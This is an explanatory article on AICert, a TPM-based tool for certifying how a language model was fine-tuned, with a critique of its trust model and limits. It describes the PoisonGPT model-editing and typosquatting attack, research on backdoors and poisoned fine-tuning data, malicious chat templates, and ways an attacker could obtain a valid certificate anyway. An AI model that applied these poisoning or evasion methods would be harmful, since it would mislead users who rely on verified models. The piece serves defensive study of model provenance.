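# AICert: Mithril Security's tool for proving how an AI model was trained

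## The problem: weights do not show where they came from

AICert is an open-source tool from Mithril Security, a French startup that specialises in secure hardware for AI, that produces a signed record of how someone trained an AI model. It runs the training job on a cloud machine whose security module records the inputs and the resulting model, then returns a certificate that links the two. The company announced the tool, with a waiting list, in July 2023 in Huynh and Hardouin's *PoisonGPT*, a blog post about a language model the company had deliberately tampered with. Version 1.0 followed in 2024. Millet's *AICert v1.0* presents it as a proof of concept and credits the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, with supporting the project.

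A language model consists mostly of weights, often billions of numbers that determine how the model continues a text. Training sets these weights by feeding the model a batch of data, measuring the error, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeating this many thousands of times. A person who opens the resulting file of weights learns almost nothing about which code, data and starting model produced it. The record of those things, called the model's provenance, has to come from somewhere else.

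Few organisations train a large model from scratch. Most download an existing model, called the base model, and train it further on a smaller dataset, which is known as fine-tuning. Many then publish the result, often on Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing models, where others download it and change it again. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Position* that such platforms do not check whether an "improved" model really results from the base model, data and procedure that its publisher names.

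### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

Standard cryptography easily solves part of this problem. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. Two people with copies of a model can therefore check that the copies match by comparing hashes instead of billions of weights.

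A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a document and that nobody has altered the document since. The signer computes the signature from the document with a private key, which stays secret, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. The check does not show whether the document is true, so a developer can sign a false account of a model's training data and the signature will still be valid.

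An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, is a document that lists the components used to make a model. The idea comes from manufacturing, where a bill of materials lists a product's parts, and from software, where it lists the packages in a program. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024), a joint article by the Future of Life Institute and Mithril, proposes that an AIBOM cover training data, procedures, costs and legal compliance. In November 2023, the United States Army issued a request for information on an AIBOM for its Project Linchpin.

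An AIBOM that includes a hash of the weights and a signature identifies a specific model and author. Readers must still take the author's word that the listed ingredients produced those weights.

### Why publishing the code and data is not enough

The natural way to test whether a model's weights came from the published code and data is to repeat the training, then compare a hash of the resulting weights with a hash of the released ones. Software developers do a similar check on compiled programs when the build is set up so that the same source code always produces the same file. With models, the hashes usually differ even if the developer told the truth.

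A computer stores most numbers to a fixed precision and rounds after each operation, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Training involves an enormous number of such sums. Most training is done on graphics processors (GPUs), which split each long sum into many parts and combine them in a pattern that depends on the hardware.

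*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Some treat numbers very close to zero as exactly zero. The same random seed gives different random numbers on different platforms, and changing the number of GPUs can change the order of the training data. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) also mentions software frameworks that choose among algorithms automatically while they run. Many frameworks offer a deterministic mode, but it guarantees the same result only on the same machine in the same environment, so a verifier with a different GPU may get a different one.

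These differences begin in the last digits of a number and grow because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. *Reproducible by Seed?* reviews work by Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing one bit of the initial weights leads to a vastly different final model. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs of the same configuration can produce meaningfully different models, and a retrained model may get individual examples wrong that the earlier model got right.

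A verifier cannot rely on an approximate match between weights either, because two honest runs may differ throughout their weights, while a malicious change may affect only a small part of them. Donaghy and colleagues raise a related worry about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours activated by a trigger in the input. A few data points can be enough to plant one, so a check that shows only that a training record is probably right could miss it.

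Training a large model also takes a lot of money and energy, so Aguirre and Millet doubt that anyone should want to repeat it just as a check.

Huynh and Hardouin's 2023 claim that replicating published weights is "practically impossible" is now too strong. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, so that anyone can replay any single training step on ordinary hardware and get the same bits. To do this, they fixed the order of every sum, every batch of data and every exchange between machines. Training took 29.5 days on six machines with eight GPUs each, and ran about five times slower than with standard optimised software. Replaying the whole run on one machine remains infeasible, so the plan is for many auditors to check different steps. A developer has to choose this method and accept the slower training in advance, so it does not help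 with models trained without it.

### PoisonGPT

Mithril's demonstration was meant to show this gap. Huynh and Hardouin started with GPT-J-6B, an open model of about six billion weights developed by the research group EleutherAI. They altered it to name Yuri Gagarin, instead of Neil Armstrong, as the first man on the moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h" in the real developer's name. In their post, they imagine a school that builds a history chatbot on the wrong copy and passes the false answer to its students.

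The alteration used Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, a method that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had developed to study how language models store facts. A model of this type passes text through a stack of layers, each of which contains a small feed-forward network. Meng and colleagues found that the networks in the middle layers matter most for recalling a fact, at the point where the model processes the last piece of the subject's name. They treat one matrix of weights there, W, as a lookup table. A vector k that stands for the subject goes in, and a vector that carries the subject's properties comes out. ROME computes k for the chosen subject, searches for an output v that makes the model give the new answer, and replaces the matrix with

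Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where C is an estimate, from Wikipedia text, of how such input vectors are usually distributed, and Λ is proportional to the gap between v and the old output Wk. The result is that Ŵk = v, with as little disturbance as possible to whatever else the matrix stores. Everything outside that one matrix stays as it was. The attacker needs no training data: Huynh and Hardouin supplied a sentence opening, the subject "first man who landed on the moon" and the new answer.

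Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-J with 2,000 false statements. In 99.9 percent of cases, the edited model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. With rephrased questions, the figure was 99.1 percent. Editing also made the model less accurate on related subjects, where it gave the correct answer the higher probability 78.9 percent of the time, down from 83.0 percent. Meng and colleagues warned that someone could use direct editing to add malicious misinformation to a model.

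Huynh and Hardouin went beyond this evidence when they wrote that the model "operates accurately" on every prompt except the target. Later tests give more reason to doubt that claim. In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) scored edited models on locality, or whether answers unrelated to an edit stay the same. ROME scored only 41 to 50 percent on three newer models. The researchers still found that malicious edits in general left most of a model's abilities intact and were hard to detect.

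Mithril's evidence that the change would escape notice came from a single benchmark, ToxiGen. The poisoned model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1 percent, and Huynh and Hardouin concluded that a platform that accepted one would have accepted the other. *ToxiGen* (2022) is a collection of more than 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. *Eureka* (2024) explains that researchers use it to test either whether a model labels statements correctly or what text it generates. Neither use involves the history of spaceflight, so an edit to one fact about the moon had no obvious reason to change the score, and the result is little evidence of what a test of factual knowledge would have found. A better argument for Mithril's conclusion is that a benchmark has a finite list of questions, and an attacker can pick a fact that is not on it.

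Inspecting the weights can reveal an edit. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the same model and editing method as Mithril. They recovered the inserted answer in 97.6 percent of test cases from the edited matrix alone, without the original weights or the question behind the edit. They also restored the model's original answer in up to 80 percent of cases by removing the strongest components of the matrix. They had trained their detector on 600 matrices edited in the same way, so it suits a defender who already suspects this kind of tampering and knows roughly where to look.

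The impersonation was the weaker half of the attack. Mithril's Huynh and Hardouin acknowledged that it relied on "a user error" and was not difficult to defend against, since Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the group's real name. Anyone who compared the fake file's hash with the original's would also have seen that they differed. But that comparison would not have shown how EleutherAI trained the original, and it does not help against a publisher who alters a model and releases it under their own name.

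Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril made the exercise public. By then users had downloaded the model more than 40 times, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). On the fake page, Mithril had warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but it had not mentioned the planted falsehood. Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that the downloads probably came from people who knew about the model and wanted to study it. Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but had not announced the upload, and Huynh conceded that more coordination could have been useful.

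Vice described PoisonGPT as a "proof-of-concept and promotional stunt", which seems fair, since Mithril's post advertised the AICert waiting list near the top and again at the end. Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, also called Mithril's framing an advertisement, and said the company had really shown how opaque training data is. But she agreed with Mithril that provenance was a key issue and said training data should be "verifiably connected to the model".

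ATLAS, a standard catalogue of attacks on AI systems, now includes Mithril's demonstration. PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry repeats the weakest piece of Mithril's evidence, the 0.1 percent difference on ToxiGen, as a sign that such a model can be difficult to detect.

Malicious uploads to Hugging Face now include real attacks as well as demonstrations. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. Some carried a Windows trojan in extra bytes at the end of the model file. In others, the chat template, a small program that prepares each prompt for the model, had been altered to add instructions the user never saw. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own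 Keys* (2026), the security company JFrog had found a fake Llama model two days before the scan, and its files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved on the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

All of these attackers hid their code around the weights or left the weights out. None of them edited a false fact into a working model, which is how PoisonGPT was made. We don't know how common such edits are, because a scan for hidden bytes and suspicious templates would not find them. An edited matrix has the same size and format as an unedited one.

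## How AICert makes and checks a certificate

AICert records a training run as it happens, instead of searching the finished weights for signs of tampering. Aguirre and Millet describe an AI builder, who trains a model and wants to show how it was trained, and a verifier, who wants to check a claim about the model, such as which data went into it. Both rely on the training machine's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that most servers already have.

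### The Trusted Platform Module

A TPM has memory separate from the rest of the computer and accepts only a fixed set of commands. It can be a chip on the motherboard or code that runs in a protected mode of the main processor. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) is the industry specification for TPMs.

When a computer starts, a small piece of firmware runs first. It hashes the next program and sends the hash to the TPM before starting that program, which then does the same for the one after it. The chain usually goes from the firmware to the boot loader and then to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Engineers call this measured boot, and they call each hash a measurement. A malicious program in the chain cannot hide its measurement, because the previous program recorded it before the malicious one started. Measured boot does not stop a machine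 from loading bad software. The specification allows a machine to enter any state, even an insecure one, but requires it to report that state accurately.

The TPM keeps the measurements in Platform Configuration Registers, or PCRs. A typical TPM has 24 of them, numbered from 0. Software cannot set a PCR to a value of its choice. It can only "extend" the register with a new measurement m, and the TPM then computes

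PCR(new) = H(PCR(old) ‖ m)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ joins two strings of bits end to end. A register can take in any number of measurements without growing, and its final value depends on all of them and on their order. Because the hash works in only one direction, nobody can take a measurement out again, as Arthur and Challener, in *Platform Configuration Registers*, point out.

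The only other way to change a PCR is to reset it to its starting value, usually all zeros. Restarting the machine does this, but it also restarts the measured boot. A few registers can be reset while the machine is running, such as PCR 16, which TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II* lists as reserved for debugging. AICert does not use any of these registers.

### Quotes and the keys that sign them

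The TPM produces a quote so that a remote verifier can check its registers. To make the quote, the TPM joins the values of the chosen registers, hashes the result and signs that hash with a private key called the attestation key. The quote doesn't include the register values, because a long list might not fit in the TPM's response. The verifier gets them separately, repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches the signed hash.

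An attacker who controls the machine might try to write a false quote and have the TPM sign it. The Trusted Computing Group prevents this with a fixed value at the start of every genuine quote. The TPM will not sign data from outside the TPM with an attestation key if the data begins with that value.

The verifier also needs to know that the attestation key belongs to a real TPM, since anyone can generate a key pair in software. The TPM has a second key, the endorsement key, which it computes from a secret random seed that never leaves the device. The manufacturer issues a certificate showing that this key belongs to a real TPM. To link the two keys, a certificate authority prepares a challenge that names the attestation key and that only the endorsement key can decrypt. The TPM returns the answer only if it holds both keys, and the authority then certifies the attestation key.

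In the Trusted Platform Module specification, the endorsement key helps to certify the attestation key but is not used to generate it. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, a page of AICert's documentation, is therefore not quite accurate when it describes the attestation key as "derived from" the endorsement key.

AICert runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where the TPM is virtual (a vTPM). According to Microsoft's *Trusted Launch*, each virtual machine gets its own vTPM, which runs in a secure environment that no virtual machine can reach. The verifier therefore has to trust Microsoft instead of a TPM manufacturer. Constellation, a separate tool that uses the same Azure feature, shows how software can check a quote from a vTPM. The quote comes with a certificate for the signing key and the chain of certificates above it. Constellation verifies the chain,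 then uses the public key in the signing key's certificate to verify the quote.

### Preparing the machine

An AICert run starts from an operating system image, which the AI builder makes once and can use for many jobs. Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023), the guide in the tool's code repository, includes a script that builds a disk with Mithril OS and uploads it to Azure. The disk also holds the software for the job in containers, which bundle a program with the files it needs. This software includes the AICert server, a program called Caddy that passes connections to it, and Axolotl, an open-source tool for fine-tuning language models.

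The script also saves an ID for each container and the PCR values that a machine should have after booting from this image. The builder's own program, the client, uses these as its expected values. If the client runs on a different computer, the builder has to copy the saved files there.

The builder then runs `aicert finetune`. The client rents a virtual machine from Azure, by default one with an Nvidia A100 GPU, and starts it from the image. As the machine boots, it records measurements of the firmware in PCRs 0 to 3 and of the kernel image in PCR 4. The kernel image also contains the first files that Linux loads and a small program that starts the kernel.

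PCRs 12 and 13 must stay at zero. According to the UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry*, a list of how Linux software uses these registers, PCR 12 normally records kernel start-up options that come from outside the image. PCR 13 records system extensions, which add files to the system as it starts. Either could change how the machine behaves without changing the kernel image. Nobody knows how to extend a register back to zero, so a zero shows that the boot process recorded neither.

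Next, the client connects to the machine over attested TLS. Ordinary TLS, the protocol that protects websites, encrypts a connection and uses a certificate to identify the server. With attested TLS, the client also requests a quote from the TPM, compares the registers with the expected values, and ends the connection if they differ.

The server also hashes its TLS certificate and adds the hash to PCR 15. The quote includes this hash, so the client can check that the certificate it received belongs to the machine that the TPM measured. Without this check, an attacker could connect the client to one machine while forwarding a genuine quote from another, correctly booted one.

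### Recording the inputs

Once the connection is open, the client sends an Axolotl configuration, a text file that lists the base model, the dataset and the training settings. The example in Mithril Security's guide fine-tunes TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on a small dataset called alpaca_2k_test. A normal configuration can simply name them, and Axolotl will download whatever version is current. AICert requires an exact version of each, which the builder gives by adding a commit ID, a hash that identifies one state of a repository:

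- `TinyLlama/TinyLlama-1.1B-intermediate-step-1431k-3T@sha1:036fa4651240b9a1487f709833b9e4b96b4c1574`
- `mhenrichsen/alpaca_2k_test@sha1:d05c1cb585e462b16532a44314aa4859cb7450c6`

The builder must also give the data file's path within the dataset, here `/alpaca_2000.parquet`. The rest of the configuration is the same as for any other Axolotl job.

The server downloads the model and the dataset, hashes them and extends PCR 14 with the result. A toy TPM with two-digit registers and measurements shows what happens if someone changes the dataset. To extend a register, it writes the old value followed by the new measurement as a four-digit number, squares that number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97.

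The register starts at 00. If the measurement of TinyLlama is 41, the TPM squares 0041 to get 1,681 and stores the remainder, 32, in the register. If the measurement of the dataset is 58, the TPM then squares 3258, and the register ends at 48. If the builder alters the dataset and its measurement becomes 59, the TPM squares 3259 instead, and the register ends at 66.

Adding the correct measurement afterwards does not fix this. The TPM squares 6658, and the register moves to 61. The builder needs a different measurement that takes 66 back to 48. The toy version has only a hundred to try, and 36 works. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, so a search like this would never finish, and nobody knows a practical shortcut. The builder could restart the machine to clear the register, but the server would then have to download and measure the inputs again.

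A TPM cannot verify that a measurement came from a particular file. A program could add the hash of alpaca_2k_test to PCR 14 and then train on different data. AICert relies on its own server to measure the files it has downloaded, so the verifier also has to check the boot registers and container IDs, which identify the software that took the measurements.

### Training with the network closed

After measuring the inputs, the server builds a container that holds them and starts Axolotl. The container has no outside connection during training, so Axolotl cannot fetch a model or data that PCR 14 does not cover.

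The machine also has its own firewall rules, separate from the containers' policy. They let programs on the machine communicate with each other, reach two internal Azure addresses and look up internet names through DNS, and they drop other traffic. Mithril Security describes the aim as letting data in while letting nothing out except the output for the person who requested it. The DNS rule is looser than that, because it allows any traffic to port 53, the usual DNS port, without checking its contents or which server receives it.

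According to Mithril's guide, changing the firewall rules would change PCR 4, and the client would then refuse to connect. This is true only if the kernel image contains the file system that holds the rules, or a hash of it, because PCR 4 does not record ordinary files that the machine reads from disk later.

### Recording the outputs

When training ends, the server hashes the output files, including the new weights, and extends PCR 8. It then requests a quote that covers all the registers. Because a single signature covers the boot software, the inputs and the outputs, the builder cannot attach the input record from one run to the weights from another.

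The server sends the client the model and the certificate, which is the signed record in a file called `attestation.json`. Mithril's documents also call this file an AIBOM, a proof file and a model card. The next run in the same folder overwrites it, so the guide recommends a separate folder for each configuration.

The registers that AICert uses hold the following:

| PCR | What AICert records | Usual use on Linux | How the verifier checks it |
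|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Firmware and its settings | Same | Tool compares it with the expected value |
| 4 | Kernel image | Boot loader and kernel image | Tool compares it with the expected value |
| 12 | Nothing; must be zero | Kernel options from outside the image | Tool compares it with zero |
| 13 | Nothing; must be zero | System extensions | Tool compares it with zero |
| 15 | Server's TLS certificate | Disk encryption key, machine ID and file system details | By hand |
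| 14 | Base model and dataset | Certificates used by the boot program shim | By hand |
| 8 | Fine-tuned model | Commands from the boot loader GRUB | By hand |

AICert uses PCRs 8, 14 and 15 for purposes other than their usual ones. The UAPI Group warns that such reuse is likely to cause problems later. AICert can limit the risk because it supplies the whole operating system, but updates to Linux components could still interfere. For example, the registry lists a service that adds the word "os-separator" to several registers, including PCRs 12, 13 and 14. If an image ran that service, PCRs 12 and 13 would no longer be zero, and anyone recalculating PCR 14 would have to include the extra word.

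### Checking the certificate

A verifier can check a certificate with the command `aicert verify` or a function in AICert's Python library. According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, this check confirms that the certificate comes from a genuine TPM and that the machine loaded the expected software, up to and including the server. The tool compares the boot registers with their known values, then prints details of the run, such as the model, dataset, training settings and compute used.

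The tool also checks the containers against the IDs that the build script saved. Container software normally identifies a container by a digest it gets when downloading it from a public registry. AICert's containers are already on the disk, and a locally saved container does not keep that digest. Mithril Security therefore uses the image ID, which the container software computes locally and which stays the same when it reloads the container from a file.

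The expected values also need a trustworthy source. If a dishonest AI builder changed the image and supplied a matching set of values, the comparison would succeed. A careful verifier would build the image from the public source code, or get the values from someone else who has done so.

PCRs 8, 14 and 15 depend on the job, so the tool has no known values for them and the verifier has to compare those hashes by hand. In the TinyLlama example, the verifier checks that the certificate lists the right commits for the model and dataset. The verifier also hashes the fine-tuned weights they received and compares the result with the output hash in the certificate. If someone had edited a fact into the weights after training, as Mithril did with PoisonGPT, the two hashes would differ. The automatic check alone shows only that a genuine AICert machine fine-tuned some model on some data.

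Mithril's instructions conflict on how AICert uses PCRs. The attestation page states that AICert puts the inputs and the final weights in "the last two PCRs", but later gives PCR 14 for the inputs and PCR 8 for the outputs. The Mithril Security overview also gives 14 and 8, so the phrase may be left over from an earlier design. The overview also lists PCRs 0 to 13 as changing at boot, although the server fills PCR 8 only after training and PCRs 12 and 13 must not change.

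The instructions on hash functions look reversed. Mithril Security tells verifiers to use SHA-256 for GitHub commits and SHA-1, an older function, for other input files. In the TinyLlama example, however, both commit IDs are labeled "sha1" and have 40 hexadecimal digits, the length of a SHA-1 hash, rather than the 64 of a SHA-256 hash. The difference affects security as well as which hash verifiers should compare. In 2017, researchers produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. A builder who prepares the dataset could try to make two versions that match in the same way, though matching the hash of a file someone else has already made is much harder.

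### The compute figure and the cost in speed

The certificate includes an estimate of compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The trainer in transformers, a widely used software library from Hugging Face, calculates this estimate from the size of the model and the amount of text processed. No hardware meter counts the operations, so the estimate is only as reliable as the software on the machine.

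Mithril Security considers this more accurate than an upper bound calculated from the GPU's peak speed and the training time. For example, training a model with 1.1 billion weights on a million tokens, or short pieces of text, takes roughly 6.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, at about six operations per weight for each token. An A100 GPU can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second at a precision often used for training. If the job lasts five minutes, the upper bound is about 9.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 14 times the estimate, because the GPU spends much of its time below peak speed.

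Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!*, the front page of the documentation, says there is "no slowdown" during training. This is plausible because AICert uses the TPM before training starts and after it ends, and in between, the GPU runs Axolotl as it would on any other machine. AICert also doesn't need the slower, repeatable training that Gensyn's method for Open-1B requires, because the certificate records the weights that one particular run produced.

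AICert adds work before and after training. The builder has to prepare the image, and the server has to hash the inputs and outputs. At two bytes per weight, TinyLlama is about 2.2 gigabytes, which a modern processor can hash in seconds. Mithril's documentation gives no timings for training with and without AICert, so the promise about speed is based on the design rather than a measurement.

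## What a certificate proves, and how far the tool got

A valid certificate supports only the claim that, on a machine running AICert's measured software, a named Axolotl configuration ran on inputs with certain hashes and produced weights with a certain hash. Other people have to check what the code and data contain. In its technical overview, Mithril Security says AICert can certify only that "a specific piece of code was executed on some data", but elsewhere the company promises much more.

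### The trust model

Without AICert, a user has to take the AI builder's word for how a model was trained. If a builder using AICert claims to train on one dataset but trains on another, the certificate contains the hash of the dataset actually used.

The user now has to trust Microsoft, which runs the machines and supplies the vTPM. Someone with enough access inside Azure could make a vTPM sign register values that never occurred, and the verifier could not detect this. Mithril Security accepts this risk and treats the cloud provider as trusted.

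Whether that is good enough depends on who is checking. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that cloud providers could act as trusted intermediaries for domestic regulation. They warn that parties to an international agreement may not find an intermediary they would all trust with such a close view of their AI work. A Chinese regulator checking an American model trained on Azure would have to rely on Microsoft.

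The user also has to trust AICert itself. A backdoor in the operating system image or the server could produce a false certificate, and a backdoor in the client could make it accept one. All the code is open source, and Mithril Security asks the community to inspect it, but that helps only if somebody competent does. In July 2024, Aguirre and Millet acknowledged that no third party had audited AICert and that its robustness was untested.

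The builder also keeps some control over the machine, since they make its image and own the Azure account it runs in. Mithril Security's guide implies that PCR 4 covers the file system but doesn't explain how. If PCR 4 doesn't cover it, a builder could replace the AICert server and the machine would still boot with the expected PCR values. An auditor should probably check this first.

A builder can also choose which runs to certify. Aguirre and Millet worry that developers will under-report how much training went into a model and how many variations they tried. A builder can still under-report these by running ten jobs and showing the certificate from only one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes certificates that a developer could not delete or decline to make, because the chips would always start in a mode that produces them. It mentions that a "limited version" of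 training certificates is already open source, apparently meaning AICert.

### Copyright, bias and compute

Mithril Security tells AI builders on its product page that they can prove they followed safety procedures during training and used no copyrighted or biased data. Millet makes a similar claim about copyrighted, biased and personal data in the announcement of version 1.0.

AICert's certificate covers every input to a single fine-tuning run, and the network is closed during training, so a document that is in neither the dataset nor the software image played no part in that run. But somebody still has to read the dataset and work out who owns each passage and under what licence. Comparing hashes won't identify copied passages, because a file that includes a paragraph from a book has a different hash from the book itself. Bias is even harder to check, because reviewers can disagree about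 whether the same examples are biased.

The claim about safety procedures holds up best. If the configuration names a dataset of refusals to dangerous requests, the certificate shows that the model was trained on it, but testing is needed to find out whether the model learned to refuse.

The base model is a much bigger gap. In Mithril's TinyLlama example, the fine-tuning data consists of 2,000 short examples, which one person could read in a few days. TinyLlama had already trained on three trillion tokens, and the certificate records nothing about them except the hash of the resulting weights. If a builder fine-tunes it on a million tokens, the certified run accounts for about one three-millionth of the text the model has processed, and roughly the same share of the compute. The base model could have trained on any number of copyrighted books, and the certificate would still be valid.

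This also limits how a regulator could use the compute figure. Aguirre and Millet say the European Union's AI Act requires providers to state how much computing power they used in training. AICert's figure covers only the last part of training, which is usually the smallest.

Mithril Security also says that end users get proof about "the model they talk to". But only someone who has the weights can hash them and check them against the certificate. Most people use a model through a website or an online service, and its operator could show them a certificate for one model while running another. Aguirre and Millet say users can't detect this substitution today. AICert doesn't solve the problem, because its certificate covers the machine that trained the model, not the one that answers the user.

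Aguirre and Millet suggest a more realistic use, which is to check whether a developer raised a model's score on a safety test by training it on the test questions. An evaluator with a certified dataset can search it for those questions. The search would miss reworded questions and anything the base model saw earlier, but an evaluator with only the weights couldn't search the training data at all.

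### Poisoned data

The joint article by the Future of Life Institute and Mithril contradicts itself on backdoors. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier can attest that the fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors", but near the end they write that the project "has yet to address the detection of poisoned models and datasets". The later statement is correct and agrees with Mithril Security's guide, which warns that AICert does not audit the code or data for threats.

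Recent experiments give little reason to expect that a verifier who knew exactly which data went into a model could find the bad examples by inspecting that data. If a verifier could, the first statement would still be defensible.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens.

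The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the only kind of training that AICert covers. They used the backdoor to make Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and it made little difference whether the researchers mixed them with 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. An attacker can therefore make the poisoned examples harder to find by using a bigger dataset, with little loss of effect.

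Anyone who read one of those documents would probably notice the gibberish or harmful answers. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of a subtler attack, which mixed 100 poisoned examples, written to look like ordinary training data, with 5,040 harmless ones from a mathematics dataset. The researchers tried several automatic filters. Most configurations found none of the 100, and the best missed more than half.

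In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) went further and gave the defender every advantage. They told a language model to love a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it answer everyday prompts briefly. Then they deleted every answer in which a keyword search or another model found a hint of the target. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching concise answers, with entries such as a conversion of 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit.

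They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on this data and asked it 50 versions of a question about its favourite thing of a certain kind. It named the United Kingdom about half the time, while models trained on clean data almost never did. A filter given the target and exact details of how the attack worked flagged only 5.8 percent of the examples. After the researchers removed those, the model still named the United Kingdom 56 percent of the time. Having another model rewrite every answer brought the figure down to 44 percent.

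The attacker in the main experiments had written the entire dataset, and the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. This limit is reassuring for a company that buys a little data from each of many suppliers. It is less so for AICert, which is meant for cases where the verifier doesn't trust the AI builder, who may well choose the whole dataset. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human readers would spot a pattern that the filters missed.

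*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI models, calls data auditing "significantly underdeveloped". It gives the example of a filter that catches 99.9 percent of poisoned text in a dataset of 100 trillion tokens. If about 287,000 poisoned tokens are enough for a backdoor, an attacker needs to plant 287 million, or 0.00029 percent of the dataset, to get that many past the filter.

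They still recommend keeping auditable records of training data, partly because investigators need them when somebody discovers bad data later. With AICert, if a dataset turned out to be poisoned a year after its release, anyone could search the published certificates for its hash and find the models trained on it. Draganov and colleagues also recommend provenance as a defence, alongside audits of the whole dataset and the finished model.

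### Would AICert have stopped PoisonGPT?

Mithril presented AICert as the answer to PoisonGPT, a model in which it had planted a false fact about the moon landing, so that attack is a fair test of the tool.

A school that downloaded the model from the misspelled "EleuterAI" page without checking anything would still have got the false answer. A missing certificate would be a warning sign only if most legitimate models had one.

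If EleutherAI had published a certificate for the real GPT-J, a school that compared hashes would have caught the swap. But an ordinary signed hash from EleutherAI would have allowed the same check without a TPM or a rented machine. AICert could not have produced the certificate, because it handles only fine-tuning and EleutherAI trained GPT-J from scratch.

A more ambitious attacker would get a certificate of their own. They could fine-tune GPT-J on thousands of ordinary examples mixed with some in which Yuri Gagarin walks on the moon. The certificate would be accurate, and `aicert verify` would succeed. Alternatively, they could edit GPT-J with ROME, upload it under a new name and use it as the base model for a short, harmless fine-tuning run. The false fact would probably survive, and the certificate would show a clean dataset.

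With AICert, a careful verifier has more evidence to examine than Mithril's original attack left. PoisonGPT's false fact existed only as a change to one matrix. To get a certificate for false training data, the attacker has to put that data online, where a search for "moon" would find it. But the verifier would have to think of searching for that word, and data like that of Draganov and colleagues contains no such word. If the attacker edited the base model instead, the certificate would point to an unfamiliar repository rather than EleutherAI's, which would give the verifier good reason to investigate.

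### Weaknesses in the design

A builder who created a clean dataset and a poisoned one with the same SHA-1 commit ID could train on the poisoned one and show verifiers the clean one. This would be difficult, because Git, the version-control software behind Hugging Face's repositories, checks for files made with the known technique for producing matching hashes. Recording a SHA-256 hash of every input file would prevent this attack.

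GPUs do nearly all the arithmetic in training, but Mithril Security documents measurements only of the machine's firmware, operating system and containers. A GPU with altered firmware could return wrong results without changing any register. Microsoft controls the GPUs in Azure, so this is mostly one more thing the verifier has to trust Microsoft for. Aguirre and Millet planned to support Azure's confidential GPUs next. Other designs already attest more of the machine.

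A certificate also depends on the security of its signature algorithm. TPMs generally sign with RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, and a large enough quantum computer could break both. Whoever did so could forge a certificate for any model and make it look years old. Mithril Security suggests storing certificates on a public ledger, which would help because certificates recorded before the break would remain credible. Security hardware also has flaws. *sec-certs* (2023) discusses a published weakness in several TPMs, including a chip that had passed two official security certifications.

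### Project status

Mithril created AICert's code repository on 4 July 2023 and last changed it on 25 June 2024, according to a copy of the project's details from 12 May 2025. At that point, the project had 15 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and two forks (copies that others can modify).

The Future of Life Institute published its joint article with Mithril on 23 July 2024, four weeks after the last recorded change to the code. AICert was their second project together, after one on controlling how customers use AI models. Aguirre and Millet described fine-tuning as a stand-in for full training and hoped that regulators could eventually build on the work to check models in their own countries. They released the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify it, including commercially.

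Their list of limitations and Mithril Security's list of coming features show how much remained to be done:

| | What AICert supports | What Mithril planned |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fine-tuning with Axolotl | Training from scratch |
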